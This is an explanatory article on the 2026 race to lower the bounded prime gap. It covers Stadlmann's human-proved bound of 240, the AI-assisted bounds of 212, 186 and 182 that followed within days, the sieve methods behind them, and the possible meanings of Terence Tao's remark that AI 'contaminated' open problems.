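# Terence Tao on AI "contaminating" open mathematical problems after the 2026 prime gap race

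## Stadlmann's prime gap record and the AI announcements that followed

On 31 August 2026 the mathematician Julia Stadlmann posted *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026), which proves that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 240. The previous record, 246, dated from 2014. Stadlmann used no AI. Three days later two AI companies, Axiom Math and OpenAI, announced proofs of the stronger bounds 212 and 186. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had worked on the 2014 record, said he was relieved that Stadlmann had published before AI "contaminated" the problem, and that he feared for the future of mathematics.

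How to interpret that remark depends a good deal on who knew what, and when, in the two weeks before the announcements. Press reports at the time contained some incorrect numbers.

### Primes and prime gap bounds

A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. There are infinitely many primes, but they become rarer among larger numbers. The gaps between them therefore tend to grow, though small gaps keep appearing. Twin primes are pairs that differ by 2, such as 17 and 19. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many such pairs. In September 2026 it was still an open problem, meaning that nobody had proved or disproved it.

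The twin prime conjecture seemed out of reach, so number theorists worked on the weaker problem of finding prime gap bounds. A prime gap bound is a number $B$ for which somebody has proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most $B$. In the papers, $p_n$ is the $n$-th prime and $H_1$ is $\liminf_{n\to\infty}(p_{n+1}-p_n)$, the smallest gap that occurs infinitely often. The conjecture is that $H_1 = 2$, and Stadlmann proved that $H_1 \le 240$.

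Every prime after 2 is odd, so every gap after the first is even, and a bound of 240 means that at least one of the 120 even numbers from 2 to 240 occurs as a gap infinitely often. The proof does not identify which one; it could be 2, or it could be only 240. A smaller bound implies every larger one, so a proof of 186 also proves 212 and 240, though possibly by a different argument.

Nobody had proved any bound until 2013, when Yitang Zhang proved one of 70,000,000. Polymath, an open online collaboration in which mathematicians pool partial results, lowered it to 4,680. James Maynard reached 600 with a different method. A second round of the collaboration, Polymath8b, lowered the bound to 246 in 2014, and it stayed there for twelve years.

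A preprint is a paper that its author makes public, usually on the arXiv server, before a journal has reviewed it. Mathematicians routinely announce results this way, as Stadlmann did. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step from the stated assumptions to the conclusion. People who write formal proofs often assume a known theorem instead of proving it, so anyone who wants to know what a formal proof establishes has to look at its assumptions.

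### A formal proof and a rumour in August

The first event of the summer came on 17 August, when Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for proving theorems, published a formal proof of the old bound, produced by its system AxiomProver. *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes* covers most of Maynard's paper and the part of Polymath8b's work that leads to 246. In a blueprint of the same title, Chen, Hariharan and colleagues break the argument into definitions, lemmas and theorems so that a human reader can follow the Lean code. The formal proof assumes only the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, a standard tool from the 1960s that describes how evenly primes spread over the possible remainders on division.

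Axiom therefore had the whole 2014 argument in machine-checkable form two weeks before Stadlmann's preprint appeared, which may partly explain how quickly the company acted in September.

On the morning of 22 August, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour on Mathstodon, a social network that many mathematicians use, that an AI company had lowered the prime gap bound "significantly" and was allegedly "sitting on the release to time for maximum marketing impact". The poster did not name the company or give the new bound, but guessed that the company might be waiting to launch a new model. A journal's embargo would have been an acceptable reason for delay, theHigherGeometer wrote, but mathematicians seldom publish in journals that have embargoes, and science by press release felt "icky". The delay also made the claim hard to check, because an improvement on 246 needs a full proof, whereas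 a counterexample to a conjecture can be put in a short message for anyone to verify. Until the company published a proof, other mathematicians had only the news that an improvement existed.

### Stadlmann's work and her decision to post

Stadlmann is an Austrian number theorist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and a former student of Maynard's. Quanta Magazine's *A New Generation of Mathematicians Pushes Prime Number Barriers* had already featured her among the young researchers following up Maynard's later work on the distribution of primes. In 2025 she published a paper improving the bounds for clusters of several primes, and she and OpenAI both drew on it the next year.

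The technology writer 梦晨 (2026) reports in *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子* that Stadlmann spent two years on the new result and used no AI tools for the mathematics, code or writing. Maynard, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, told the press that computational methods are one of her strengths and were key to this result.

The preprint supports him. Much of the difficulty was computational. To get 240, Stadlmann needed exact integrals of polynomials in 49 variables, because even small errors can spoil the answer. Standard software was too slow for this. A single computation with 10 variables could take ten minutes or more, and the time seemed to grow exponentially. She replaced the integration with recursion and matrix multiplication, but her program could still take days for one set of entries and used a great deal of memory.

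Stadlmann's bound of 240 is the smallest improvement the method allows, because it gives bounds only at certain values and 240 is the next one below 246. Polymath8b had worked with polynomials of degree up to 27. Stadlmann went only to degree 21 and still beat the old record, which she took as a sign that the method could produce better bounds. She cites "limited resources and limited time" and presents "this modest improvement as a proof of concept". Near the end of the paper, she writes that she had developed more general versions of her main propositions to prove better bounds, but "due to time limitations, this paper only proves the minimal possible improvement".

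According to 梦晨, Stadlmann had a first proof some months earlier and was working on a stronger result when she heard that OpenAI was about to publish on the same problem. She then posted the version she had, saying that she could not compete with a company's computing power. 梦晨's account of this is second-hand, but Kowal (2026), in *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni*, also gives the reports about OpenAI as a reason for the timing, and the state of the preprint is consistent with this.

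Stadlmann mentions neither OpenAI nor AI in her 34-page paper, which she finished in a hurry. She promises to upload her code once she has had time to add comments for readers. She opens the last section by announcing the end of the proof of 246, when she means 240, and gives the largest polynomial degree as 21 in the introduction but 19 later on. Neither slip affects the argument, and both are what one would expect from someone who had planned to spend the autumn on a better bound but found she had only days.

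Her choice makes sense because once a proof of a lower number is public, a proof of 240 is no longer a new theorem. It can still contain a new method, but its author then has to persuade people to look at the method. She posted on 31 August, and 240 was the best published bound for the next three days.

### The announcements of 3 September

Axiom Math was first to announce a result, a bound of 212 that Charton, Hong and seven colleagues proved in *A new bound for small gaps between primes*. Within hours, OpenAI announced a bound of 186 and released *Improved short gaps between primes*. The dates MathWorld lists for the two papers do not follow the order of the announcements.

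| | Axiom Math | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | 212 | 186 |
| Date on the paper | 3 September | 30 August |
| Public announcement | 3 September | 3 September, hours after Axiom |
| Who gets the byline | Nine people | The company; it attributes the proof to its model GPT-6 Astra |
| What came with the paper | The Lean library for the older bound 246 was already public | A Lean file, a program that checks the numerical part, and tables of coefficients |
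| Relation to Stadlmann's preprint | Builds on it | OpenAI calls her 240 "independent concurrent work" |

The abstract of Axiom's paper gives Stadlmann's result first and continues "Building on her work". Kowal says the company's researchers took her ideas and put them into a system for automated theorem proving. He adds that mathematicians think 212 is close to what Stadlmann could have reached herself with more time and computing power. If that is right, Axiom largely supplied in those three days what she had said she lacked. The people involved also knew her field. Jesse Thorner, one of the paper's nine authors, had also worked on the August blueprint, and Stadlmann thanks him in her preprint for support and helpful conversations.

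OpenAI's case is harder to judge. By the company's own account, its proof did not need Stadlmann's 240 preprint. The proof did need her earlier work, which OpenAI cites openly. The abstract credits her, along with the Polymath project, with some of the estimates behind the proof, and one of the main tools is a construction from her 2025 paper. The proof is therefore independent of the preprint, but it would be misleading to say that about Stadlmann's work as a whole.

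OpenAI dated its paper one day before Stadlmann posted hers, but the paper cites her bound of 240. Either someone at the company knew of her result before it was public, or someone changed the text after the date on its first page. The reference list gives her paper as forthcoming, which favours the first explanation. In that case, each side knew something of the other's result before either had published.

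The rumour's main claim was right. On the evening of 3 September theHigherGeometer noted that the big AI company had brought the bound down to 186 "as rumoured". If the date on the paper is correct, OpenAI had a written proof four days before announcing it, and if the rumour of 22 August was about this proof, the company had some version of it at least twelve days before. It is less certain that OpenAI was holding the result back for a launch. GPT-6 Astra came out that same week, as the rumour had suggested, but the announcement also came within hours of Axiom's, and people who followed the day's events suspected that Axiom's news had prompted OpenAI to announce sooner. Both may be true, since OpenAI could have been waiting for the launch and then moved the announcement forward because of Axiom.

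OpenAI released more material than Axiom did, and more than Stadlmann had been able to prepare. OpenAI's Lean file derives the theorem from two kinds of assumptions. Some are bounds on exponential sums, which go back to deep work by Pierre Deligne in the 1970s. The others are numerical lower bounds on certain integrals, which a separate Python program verifies. Axiom's August formalization of 246 assumed only one textbook theorem. Both companies could say they had a formal proof, but the Lean code for 186 leaves more of the work outside the file.

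Tao mentioned a third company, which theHigherGeometer could not identify. Others online took it to be Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, because of social media posts suggesting a result similar to OpenAI's. 梦晨 names Claude Opus 5.1 and gives its bound as 260, but this is weaker than the bound Polymath8b proved in 2014, so the figure cannot be right if the result was an improvement. The same article gives Axiom's bound as 220, while the company's paper gives 212. It is unclear from these accounts what Claude proved, in what form, and on whose earlier work.

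### Other prime gap results of the same weeks

By the middle of September the story had reached general readers, mostly as a contest between a person and a machine. Mackenzie (2026) placed OpenAI "at the center of another controversy over machines tackling big math problems" in the Science News article *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it*. The description fits OpenAI's paper better than Axiom's, which nine people signed and which starts from Stadlmann's method.

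Some of the coverage also confused this episode with separate work on unusually large prime gaps. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had improved the known estimate for such gaps in late August, and OpenAI's *Improved long gaps between primes* contains a result on the same question by GPT-6 Astra. The question there is how large the largest gap between consecutive primes up to some number $X$ must be, and the answer grows with $X$. Records for these large gaps neither imply nor contradict a bound on the small gaps that recur infinitely often, and Stadlmann's bound of 240 plays no part in them.

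Results on small gaps kept coming. MathWorld lists S. Kintali's *Improved Bounded Gaps Between Primes* with the date 1 September, between Stadlmann's preprint and the company announcements. On 4 September, one day after OpenAI announced its record, *Prime gaps at most 182* (Sharifi, 2026) lowered the bound again, to 182. The manuscript is on the UCLA mathematics department's website and lists OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra as the author and a single mathematician, Sharifi, as the person who prompted it.

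Also on 4 September, Song and Yue (2026) submitted *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, in which they prove a bound of 236, to a cryptography preprint server. A week earlier, that would have beaten the record by ten. In their abstract, they trace the problem's history from Zhang to Stadlmann's 240 and present their own bound as the next step, without mentioning 212 or 186.

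## How prime gap bounds are proved and what each 2026 result added

Every bound from 70,000,000 down to 186 comes from the same kind of argument. Number theorists fix a pattern of $k$ whole numbers, prove that infinitely many shifts of it contain at least two primes, and take its width as the bound. Patterns with fewer numbers can be narrower, so researchers try to make the proof work for a smaller $k$. Maynard needed $k = 105$ in 2013, and Polymath8b needed 50. In 2026, Stadlmann got to 49, Axiom Math to 45 and OpenAI to 40.

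### Admissible tuples

Some patterns are useless because every shift of them contains a multiple of the same prime. For example, shifting (0, 2, 4) by $n$ gives $n$, $n+2$ and $n+4$. Divided by 3, the numbers 0, 2 and 4 leave remainders 0, 2 and 1, which are all the possible remainders, so one of the three shifted numbers is always a multiple of 3. The only shift made up of three primes is therefore 3, 5, 7.

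The pattern (0, 2, 6) does not have this problem. Its numbers are all even, they leave only the remainders 0 and 2 when divided by 3, and three numbers cannot cover all the remainders for a larger prime, since there are at least five. Shifting the pattern gives prime triples such as (5, 7, 11), (11, 13, 17) and (17, 19, 23).

A list of $k$ different whole numbers is an admissible $k$-tuple if, for every prime $p$, its members miss at least one of the $p$ possible remainders when divided by $p$. Only the primes up to $k$ need checking. The 40-tuple in OpenAI's paper starts 0, 2, 6, 12, 20 and ends at 186. No member leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, or remainder 4 when divided by 5.

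Number theorists expect every admissible tuple to have infinitely many shifts in which all the members are prime. They have not proved this for any tuple with more than one member, and for (0, 2) it is the twin prime conjecture. For some values of $k$, they can prove a weaker statement, written DHL[$k$, 2]: every admissible $k$-tuple has infinitely many shifts containing at least two primes. Those two primes are no further apart than the width of the tuple, so the narrowest admissible $k$-tuple gives the best bound. A proof for $k = 3$ would give a bound of 6.

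Years ago, computer searches settled the narrowest widths for these values of $k$: 246 for $k = 50$, 240 for 49, 212 for 45 and 186 for 40. *A fixed-profile proof for prime gaps of at most 182* (2026), an expository version of the proof, explains that the later bound of 182 corresponds to $k = 39$.

The minimum widths are further evidence against 梦晨's figures of 220 for Axiom and 260 for Claude. The first falls between the minimum widths for $k = 46$ (216) and $k = 47$ (226), and the second between those for $k = 52$ (254) and $k = 53$ (264), so this method would produce neither. The 236 that Song and Yue announced is the minimum width for $k = 48$.

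The value of $k$ is in some ways more informative than the bound, because finding the width is a separate problem whose answer depends on the number system. *Admissible sets of integers in imaginary quadratic fields of class number 1* (2026) studies that problem for the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form $a + bi$ with $a$ and $b$ integers, and for several similar systems. It proves that infinitely many pairs of Gaussian primes have a squared distance of at most 218.

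### The Maynard sieve

Fix an admissible tuple $h_1, \dots, h_k$ and consider the whole numbers $n$ between $x$ and $2x$, where $x$ is very large. For a typical $n$ the chance that $n + h_i$ is prime is about $1/\log x$, so on average the $k$ shifted numbers contain far less than one prime. The remedy is to give each $n$ a weight $\nu(n) \ge 0$ that favours the promising cases, where the shifted numbers have few small prime factors. If the weighted average number of primes is above 1, then at least one $n$ must have two. In symbols, the aim is to show that

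$$\sum_{x \le n \le 2x} \nu(n)\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} 1_{\mathbb{P}}(n+h_i) - 1\right) > 0,$$

where $1_{\mathbb{P}}$ is 1 for primes and 0 for other numbers.

The weight for each $n$ is the square of a sum of coefficients, so it is never negative. The sum has one coefficient for each list of divisors $d_1, \dots, d_k$ in which $d_i$ divides $n + h_i$. The coefficients depend on a function $F(t_1, \dots, t_k)$, where $t_i = \log d_i / \log R$ measures the size of $d_i$ against a cutoff $R$. In the basic version, $F$ is zero unless $t_1 + \dots + t_k \le 1$, which limits the product of the divisors to at most $R$.

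Expanding the square turns the problem into one about primes in arithmetic progressions, meaning primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a modulus $q$. Each modulus combines two lists of divisors, so it can be as large as $R^2$. The allowable size of $R$ therefore depends on how well number theorists understand primes in progressions with large moduli.

The level of distribution $\theta$ measures this. Charton and colleagues define it by requiring, for every $A > 0$, that

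$$\sum_{q \le x^\theta} \max_{(a,q)=1}\left|\pi(x;q,a) - \frac{\pi(x)}{\varphi(q)}\right| \ll_A \frac{x}{(\log x)^A}.$$

Here $\pi(x)$ counts the primes up to $x$, $\pi(x;q,a)$ counts those that leave remainder $a$ on division by $q$, and $\varphi(q)$ is the number of remainders that share no factor with $q$. The condition is that the primes are spread almost evenly among those remainders, on average over all moduli up to $x^\theta$. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem establishes this for every $\theta$ below $1/2$. Since the moduli go up to $R^2$, the cutoff is $R = x^{\theta/2}$.

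What remains is a problem in calculus. As $x$ grows, the weighted average number of primes approaches $\theta/2$ times a ratio of integrals, and the largest value that this ratio can take is

$$M_k = \sup_F \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_i(F)}{I(F)}, \qquad I(F) = \int F^2, \qquad J_i(F) = \int \left(\int F \, dt_i\right)^2 .$$

The average is above 1 for some $F$ if $M_k > 2/\theta$. Bombieri–Vinogradov allows any $\theta < 1/2$, so $M_k > 4$ is enough, because $\theta$ can be taken as close to $1/2$ as needed.

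The ratio depends heavily on the choice of $F$. A constant $F$ gives $2k/(k+1)$, which stays below 2 however large $k$ is. To get a larger ratio, Maynard used combinations of symmetric polynomials. For a fixed set of polynomials, the best combination comes from the largest eigenvalue of a matrix whose entries are integrals, so the last step is a large but routine computation.

$M_k$ grows roughly like $\log k$, so it eventually exceeds any threshold. Any positive $\theta$ therefore gives a finite bound, and a larger $\theta$ gives a smaller bound. If $\theta$ could be arbitrarily close to 1, as the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture predicts, the threshold would fall to 2, $k = 5$ would be enough, and the bound would be 12.

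There is also a limit from above. Polymath8b proved that $M_k \le \frac{k}{k-1}\log k$, which puts a ceiling on the basic criterion for each $k$:

| $k$ | Narrowest width | Ceiling on $M_k$ | Who proved the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 246 | 3.992 | Polymath8b |
| 49 | 240 | 3.973 | Stadlmann |
| 45 | 212 | 3.893 | Charton and colleagues |
| 40 | 186 | 3.783 | OpenAI |
| 39 | 182 | 3.760 | GPT-6 Astra, prompted by Sharifi |

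All of these ceilings are below 4, so even Polymath8b could not have reached 246 with the basic criterion. The ceilings for later results are further below 4. Polymath8b and the later papers made up the difference by letting $F$ extend beyond the region $t_1 + \dots + t_k \le 1$. This increases the ratio, but it also produces larger moduli, for which the distribution of primes is harder to control.

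### The steps from 2005 to 2014

Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım introduced the weighted sum in 2005, with a simpler $F$ that depended only on the total $t_1 + \dots + t_k$. They proved that $\liminf (p_{n+1} - p_n)/\log p_n = 0$, which means that some gaps are arbitrarily small compared with the average gap. Their method needed a level of distribution above $1/2$ to give a fixed bound, but the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem gives only levels below $1/2$. Under the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, their method would give a bound of 16.

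Zhang got past $1/2$ in 2013 by considering only smooth moduli, those with no large prime factors. According to 梦晨's summary of Tao's account, Zhang had rediscovered an observation of Yoichi Motohashi and Pintz and combined it with older work by Enrico Bombieri, John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec that had gone out of fashion. The first Polymath round, Polymath8a, strengthened Zhang's estimates and reduced his bound of 70,000,000 to 4,680.

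Maynard instead let $F$ depend on each $t_i$ separately, and Tao independently found much the same idea. It was so effective that Maynard reached a bound of 600 using only Bombieri–Vinogradov, without Zhang's estimates. In its August blueprint, Axiom Math derives both 600 and 246 from a single general version of this argument.

To get from 600 to 246, Polymath8b needed better numerical optimisation, with a final computation that took two weeks, and a way to enlarge the region for $F$. OpenAI's paper puts the idea behind the enlargement in one line. Let $A$ be the sum over divisors before squaring, and let $B$ be a similar sum over a smaller region, chosen to approximate $A$ when $n + h_i$ is prime. Then

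$$A^2 = 2AB - B^2 + (A-B)^2.$$

The last term is never negative, so dropping it leaves a valid lower bound. The remaining products $AB$ and $B^2$ have smaller moduli than $A^2$, so $A$ can extend a little further than before. The full $A^2$ still appears in the part of the sum that does not involve primes, but that part only requires counting whole numbers in progressions, which is easy even for much larger moduli.

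Polymath8b tried combining Maynard's weights with Zhang's stronger estimates, but the restriction to smooth moduli shrinks the region for $F$. Stadlmann explains that the combination gives a net gain for clusters of three or more primes, but not for pairs. The record for pairs therefore continued to rely on Bombieri–Vinogradov, although better estimates existed.

### What was new in Stadlmann's proof

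Stadlmann found a way to use both kinds of estimate at once. She sets $t_i = \log d_i / \log x$ for each divisor $d_i$, so the usual region is $t_1 + \dots + t_k \le 1/4$. She then adds a thin layer of points whose total is slightly above $1/4$ and whose coordinates larger than a threshold $\delta$ do not add up to too much.

The condition works because estimates like Zhang's need a modulus that splits into factors of prescribed sizes. A coordinate below $\delta$ contributes only primes smaller than $x^\delta$. If a modulus has many of these small primes, one can multiply them in one at a time and stop when the product reaches the required size, overshooting by at most a factor of $x^\delta$. Limiting the large coordinates guarantees enough of these small primes, which Charton and colleagues compare to "small change".

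Stadlmann could not simply quote the existing estimates, because her moduli can have a prime factor as large as $x^{1/4}$. Both Polymath8a's theorems and her own earlier ones exclude such moduli, so she had to prove versions with weaker conditions. Her earlier paper, published in 2025 and first released as a preprint, Stadlmann (2023), had taken the distribution of primes over smooth moduli up to $x^{1/2+1/40}$, compared with Polymath8a's $x^{1/2+7/300}$. The gain came from exploiting a sum over one variable that earlier authors had treated trivially.

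For the bound of 240 she used a simple version of the new region. The coordinates may add up to at most 0.2605 in total. Those above $\delta = 0.028$ may add up to at most 0.15 if there are one or two of them, and 0.17 if there are more. Combined with Polymath8b's enlargement, this allows moduli up to $x^{0.506}$, which is barely past the Bombieri–Vinogradov limit but was enough to remove one member from the tuple.

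Stadlmann also replaced direct integration with a recursion. The boundary at $\delta$ cuts the region into awkward pieces, and integrating over them one variable at a time produces too many different polynomials to manage. She sorted the coordinates into those below and those above $\delta$. On each piece the integral is a polynomial in $\delta$, and the recursion gives its coefficients for $k$ variables from those for $k-1$.

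The preprint gives the least detail on its last step. Stadlmann writes that for $k = 49$ she obtained a ratio above 1 (above 4 in the usual scaling), but she prints neither the value nor the polynomial, so readers with only the preprint would have to redo the computation to confirm it. The theoretical part does not depend on this computation. It also includes general results that she did not need for the bound of 240, such as a substitute for the prime indicator that would allow larger regions.

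### How Axiom Math got from 240 to 212

Charton and colleagues write that the analytic ideas behind the bound of 212 "originated from Stadlmann". They call her region the Stadlmann support, and several of their definitions, including those of the sieve and its key integrals, match hers almost word for word. An appendix goes through her preprint statement by statement and records what they used unchanged, specialised or strengthened.

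The strengthening is real mathematics, though it stays within Stadlmann's framework. She had begun to state her estimates in terms of the particular factors that each proof needs, but sometimes settled for a simpler and more restrictive condition. They use the particular factors for all five estimates. To decide whether the moduli factor suitably, they check the whole continuous range of possibilities instead of a worst case, as she had done, and this admits regions that a worst-case test would reject. They also fill in the argument for moduli very close to $x^{1/2}$, where neither Bombieri–Vinogradov nor the newer estimates apply directly.

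Stadlmann had picked parameters she could verify by hand. Axiom's team also searched for better ones with "extensive numerical experimentation" on a computer cluster, then confirmed the result in exact rational arithmetic. For $k = 45$ their ratio is 4.00438, just above the threshold of 4. It is hard to say how much of the improvement from 49 to 45 came from the sharper conditions and how much from the search, because the sharper conditions gave the search more room.

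### What was new in OpenAI's proof

OpenAI's proof also extends the region beyond the Bombieri–Vinogradov range, and goes much further than Stadlmann's. The sum $A$ runs over divisor products up to about $x^{0.2743}$, and the smaller sum $B$ up to $x^{0.2499}$. The products $AB$ then have moduli up to $x^{0.5242}$, compared with Stadlmann's $x^{0.506}$. This required a better way to decide which moduli are acceptable.

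The relevant property is dense divisibility. A number is $Y$-densely divisible if, for every size up to the number itself, it has a divisor within a factor $Y$ of that size. The divisors of 30 are 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 10, 15 and 30, and each is at most twice the one before, so 30 is 2-densely divisible. But 26 is not 2-densely divisible, because its divisors jump from 2 to 13. The strongest estimates need triple dense divisibility, where the factors must themselves split in a controlled way.

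Under a criterion of Sarajian and Weingartner, a modulus $Q$ without repeated prime factors has this property if every prime factor $p$ above $Y$ satisfies $p^3 \le Y Q_{<p}$, where $Q_{<p}$ is the product of the prime factors of $Q$ smaller than $p$. $Q$ is the least common multiple of two numbers, $D$ from the sum $A$ and $E$ from the sum $B$, and the weights have to be fixed without knowing which $D$ will be paired with which $E$. OpenAI's main new step is to write $p^3 = f(p)g(p)$ and impose one condition on $D$ using $f$ and a complementary one on $E$ using $g$. If both conditions hold and $Q$ is large enough to need the stronger estimates, $Q$ satisfies the criterion. Small primes in either number can then make up for a large prime in the other, and neither number has to be smooth.

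OpenAI's version also uses a more detailed function $F$. Stadlmann's argument treats any divisor above $x^\delta$ as a single block, even if it is a product of many small primes. OpenAI's $F$ accounts for the larger prime factors of each divisor, so it can keep cases that a test based on size alone would exclude.

Finally, the proof recovers part of the term $(A-B)^2$ that Polymath8b had dropped, using the minorant from Stadlmann's 2025 paper. This is a function that never exceeds the prime indicator but is easier to control in arithmetic progressions. The minorant loses at most 0.002% of the primes' total weight and has a level of distribution of 0.5253 for suitable moduli.

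Much of OpenAI's proof is borrowed. The weights come from Maynard, the enlargement of the region from Polymath8b, and the distribution estimates from Polymath8a and Stadlmann. OpenAI extended one of these estimates to triply densely divisible moduli, along lines Stadlmann's 2025 paper had indicated. According to OpenAI's paper, Polymath8b had also proposed the general plan of using dense divisibility to enlarge the region, but saw no good way to evaluate the integrals when $k$ is around 50. Stadlmann got around this with her recursion, and OpenAI with a step function on a fine grid, whose integrals a program can bound rigorously. The complementary conditions on $D$ and $E$ have the best claim to being a new idea, and their proof takes less than a page.

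Computing also mattered here, but differently from Axiom's case. The freedom to choose $f$ and $g$ gave the optimisation more options to search, so the theory and the numerical search were designed around each other. The resulting proof is hard to take in as a whole because its main numerical inequality depends on long tables of coefficients that a person can check only by running the program.

### The bound of 182 and the figure for Claude

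The proof of 182 is also numerical. *A fixed-profile proof for prime gaps of at most 182* describes $F$ by 726 rational coefficients in 39 variables. It first evaluates the criterion on a larger region where the integrals are easy, which leaves a surplus of about 0.000277. It then subtracts at most 0.000211 for the parts of that region where the distribution estimates do not hold. The remaining surplus of about 0.000065 proves the theorem. Because this surplus is so small, the same $F$ probably cannot be extended to $k = 38$, where the narrowest width is 176.

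Anthropic appears not to have published a method for Claude's result, so there is no argument to compare with the others.

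## What Tao wrote and what "contaminated" can mean

Tao expressed his relief and his fear for mathematics on Mathstodon on 3 September, within hours of the companies' announcements. He also praised Stadlmann's work and called the episode an "unedifying spectacle", and theHigherGeometer agreed in a reply that evening.

Tao's praise was for Stadlmann's paper, which proved the weaker theorem. According to 梦晨, he called it an outstanding effort in the spirit of the original Polymath8b argument, and noted that she had worked alone, using traditional numerical computation and not modern AI. He evidently cared about her method as well as her result of 240.

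What Tao meant by contamination is less obvious, but his relief makes sense if it starts when an AI answer becomes public. He can hardly have meant that an AI system had worked on the problem, because Axiom Math had published its AI-written formal proof of the old bound two weeks before Stadlmann posted, and that changed little for anyone trying to improve the bound. Nor can he have meant that an AI system had privately solved the problem. OpenAI's paper is dated 30 August, so by that definition Stadlmann was a day too late and Tao had nothing to be relieved about. The August rumour is a borderline case, because it gave nobody a number or a method, but the news about OpenAI had apparently already changed Stadlmann's plans.

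### Four senses of the word

A public AI solution could contaminate a problem in at least four ways:

- In the evidential sense, people who solve the problem later can no longer show that their work is independent of AI.
- In the credit sense, other mathematicians discount later human work as a rerun of what a machine has already done.
- In the motivational sense, people leave the problem because they think AI has spoiled it, or because it seems saturated, meaning that further progress looks as if it would need very large amounts of computing.
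- In the intellectual sense, the known answer fixes how everyone thinks about the problem, and nobody looks for another approach.

These senses can apply separately. The evidential sense is about what a reader can infer from a paper, and it would apply even if every reader were generous. Stadlmann's preprint does not mention AI, so a reader who has only the preprint relies mostly on its date. On 31 August the date was nearly enough to rule out AI help, because nobody had published an AI proof of any bound below 246 and OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6 Astra. By 4 September a single mathematician, Sharifi, had prompted that model to produce a proof of 182. From then on, a reader of a new paper on prime gaps had to consider that the author might have copied from OpenAI's proof or asked the model for a new one. The release of the model therefore did at least as much evidential damage as the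 publication of the proof.

The credit sense depends on how people assign recognition, and the press coverage shows how quickly they can start to give a result less of it. 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026) claimed on 4 September that people had needed twelve years to get from 246 to 240, and AI three days to get from 240 to 186. Both halves of the comparison are wrong. Stadlmann spent two years on her result, not twelve, and OpenAI's proof did not start from 240 and was probably finished before she posted hers. But the comparison is easy to remember, and it makes her theorem look like a starting point for OpenAI's.

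Motivational contamination is the easiest of the four to check, at least in principle, because one could count how many people work on a problem before and after an AI solves it. Intellectual contamination is the hardest, because one would have to show that the AI solution kept people from having ideas they would otherwise have had.

A familiar approach may hold people back, but in the best recent example that approach came from people rather than AI. Erdős problem #1196, from 1966, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. People who had tried to solve it had apparently begun by restating it in terms of probability. A GPT model solved it in its original terms, and Tao thought the solution implicitly established a link between whole numbers and probability. AI solutions may well create new habits of this kind, but people working on open problems already had them.

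### Which senses Tao's writing supports

Tao's writing over the following weeks best supports the motivational sense. Within days of the post, he imagined a history in which AI companies race through the prime gap problem in 2005 and mathematicians then abandon it as saturated. In a passage Willison (2026) quoted on 9 September, he wrote that good open problems are being mined "in a non-renewable fashion".

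Contamination describes any damage to the prime gap problem better than the mining metaphor does. A mined-out seam is gone, whereas contaminated ground is still there but people avoid it. The twin prime conjecture and every bound below 182 were still open in September, so if the episode damaged the problem, it did so by making it less attractive.

Support for the credit sense is less direct. Tao's relief about the timing fits a concern with credit, because a three-day head start matters a great deal for who is credited with a record but much less for whether anyone wants to work on prime gaps in 2027. He returned to the subject in October, after OpenAI released a large collection of AI-generated results (its catalogue later listed 719 manuscripts). According to EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026), he said the release had disrupted some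 junior researchers' projects. This remark supports the credit and motivational senses about equally, because a doctoral student whose half-finished theorem appears in such a catalogue loses both the recognition and much of the reason to finish.

The evidential reading of "contaminated" is mostly interpretation, though it fits Tao's habits and his emphasis on Stadlmann having worked without AI. In January 2026, when an AI system had solved Erdős problem #728 more or less autonomously, Tao considered carefully whether the solution was new. He wrote that, to the best of his and his colleagues' knowledge, nobody had published the result before, though they had found similar results with similar proofs. For most earlier problems of this kind, someone had later found a solution in the literature. Tao then added that the methods of an earlier paper by Carl Pomerance also solve #728, as Pomerance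 showed in a short note, although the AI solution was the first to address the problem explicitly. Tao was asking the evidential question of where a result had come from and what its author could have known, but he was asking it about an AI system, which doesn't show that he had the same worry about people in September.

The intellectual sense has the least support. Tao often complains that AI solutions bring little understanding, but that is different from claiming that a known solution stops people from finding better ones. He comes closest to the second claim in an August talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians, where, as 梦晨 reports, he compared keeping automated solvers away from some problems to the social pressure against spoilers. A spoiler does harm just by revealing the answer, however good the explanation that comes with it. But someone who has heard a film's ending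 has lost some enjoyment but can still think about the film in new ways, so the comparison does not fully amount to a claim of intellectual contamination.

### Scooping, plagiarism and benchmark contamination

Scooping means publishing a result before someone else who was already working on it. Nobody scooped Stadlmann on 240, but OpenAI may have scooped her on the better bounds she was still working towards. If so, she lost a race in the way researchers always have. Contamination also affects people who had not started on the problem but might have picked it up a few years later.

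Plagiarism is presenting someone else's work as one's own. Axiom's result builds on a three-day-old preprint, but it isn't plagiarism, because Charton and colleagues credit Stadlmann openly and in detail. The problem could still be contaminated for her, since an AI company could contaminate a problem even if it cited everyone correctly.

A dispute in another field that same month shows why the terms need separating. Guillen (2026) recounts in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a result with Levent Alpöge on the Euler equations, which describe the flow of fluids without friction. They had found that solutions can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster also made serious allegations of misconduct against OpenAI. The next day OpenAI announced a similar breakdown for the Navier–Stokes equations,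 which include friction. Whether OpenAI did anything wrong depends on what it knew and how it learned it, which the order of the announcements cannot settle. The effect on everyone else who studies these equations is the same either way.

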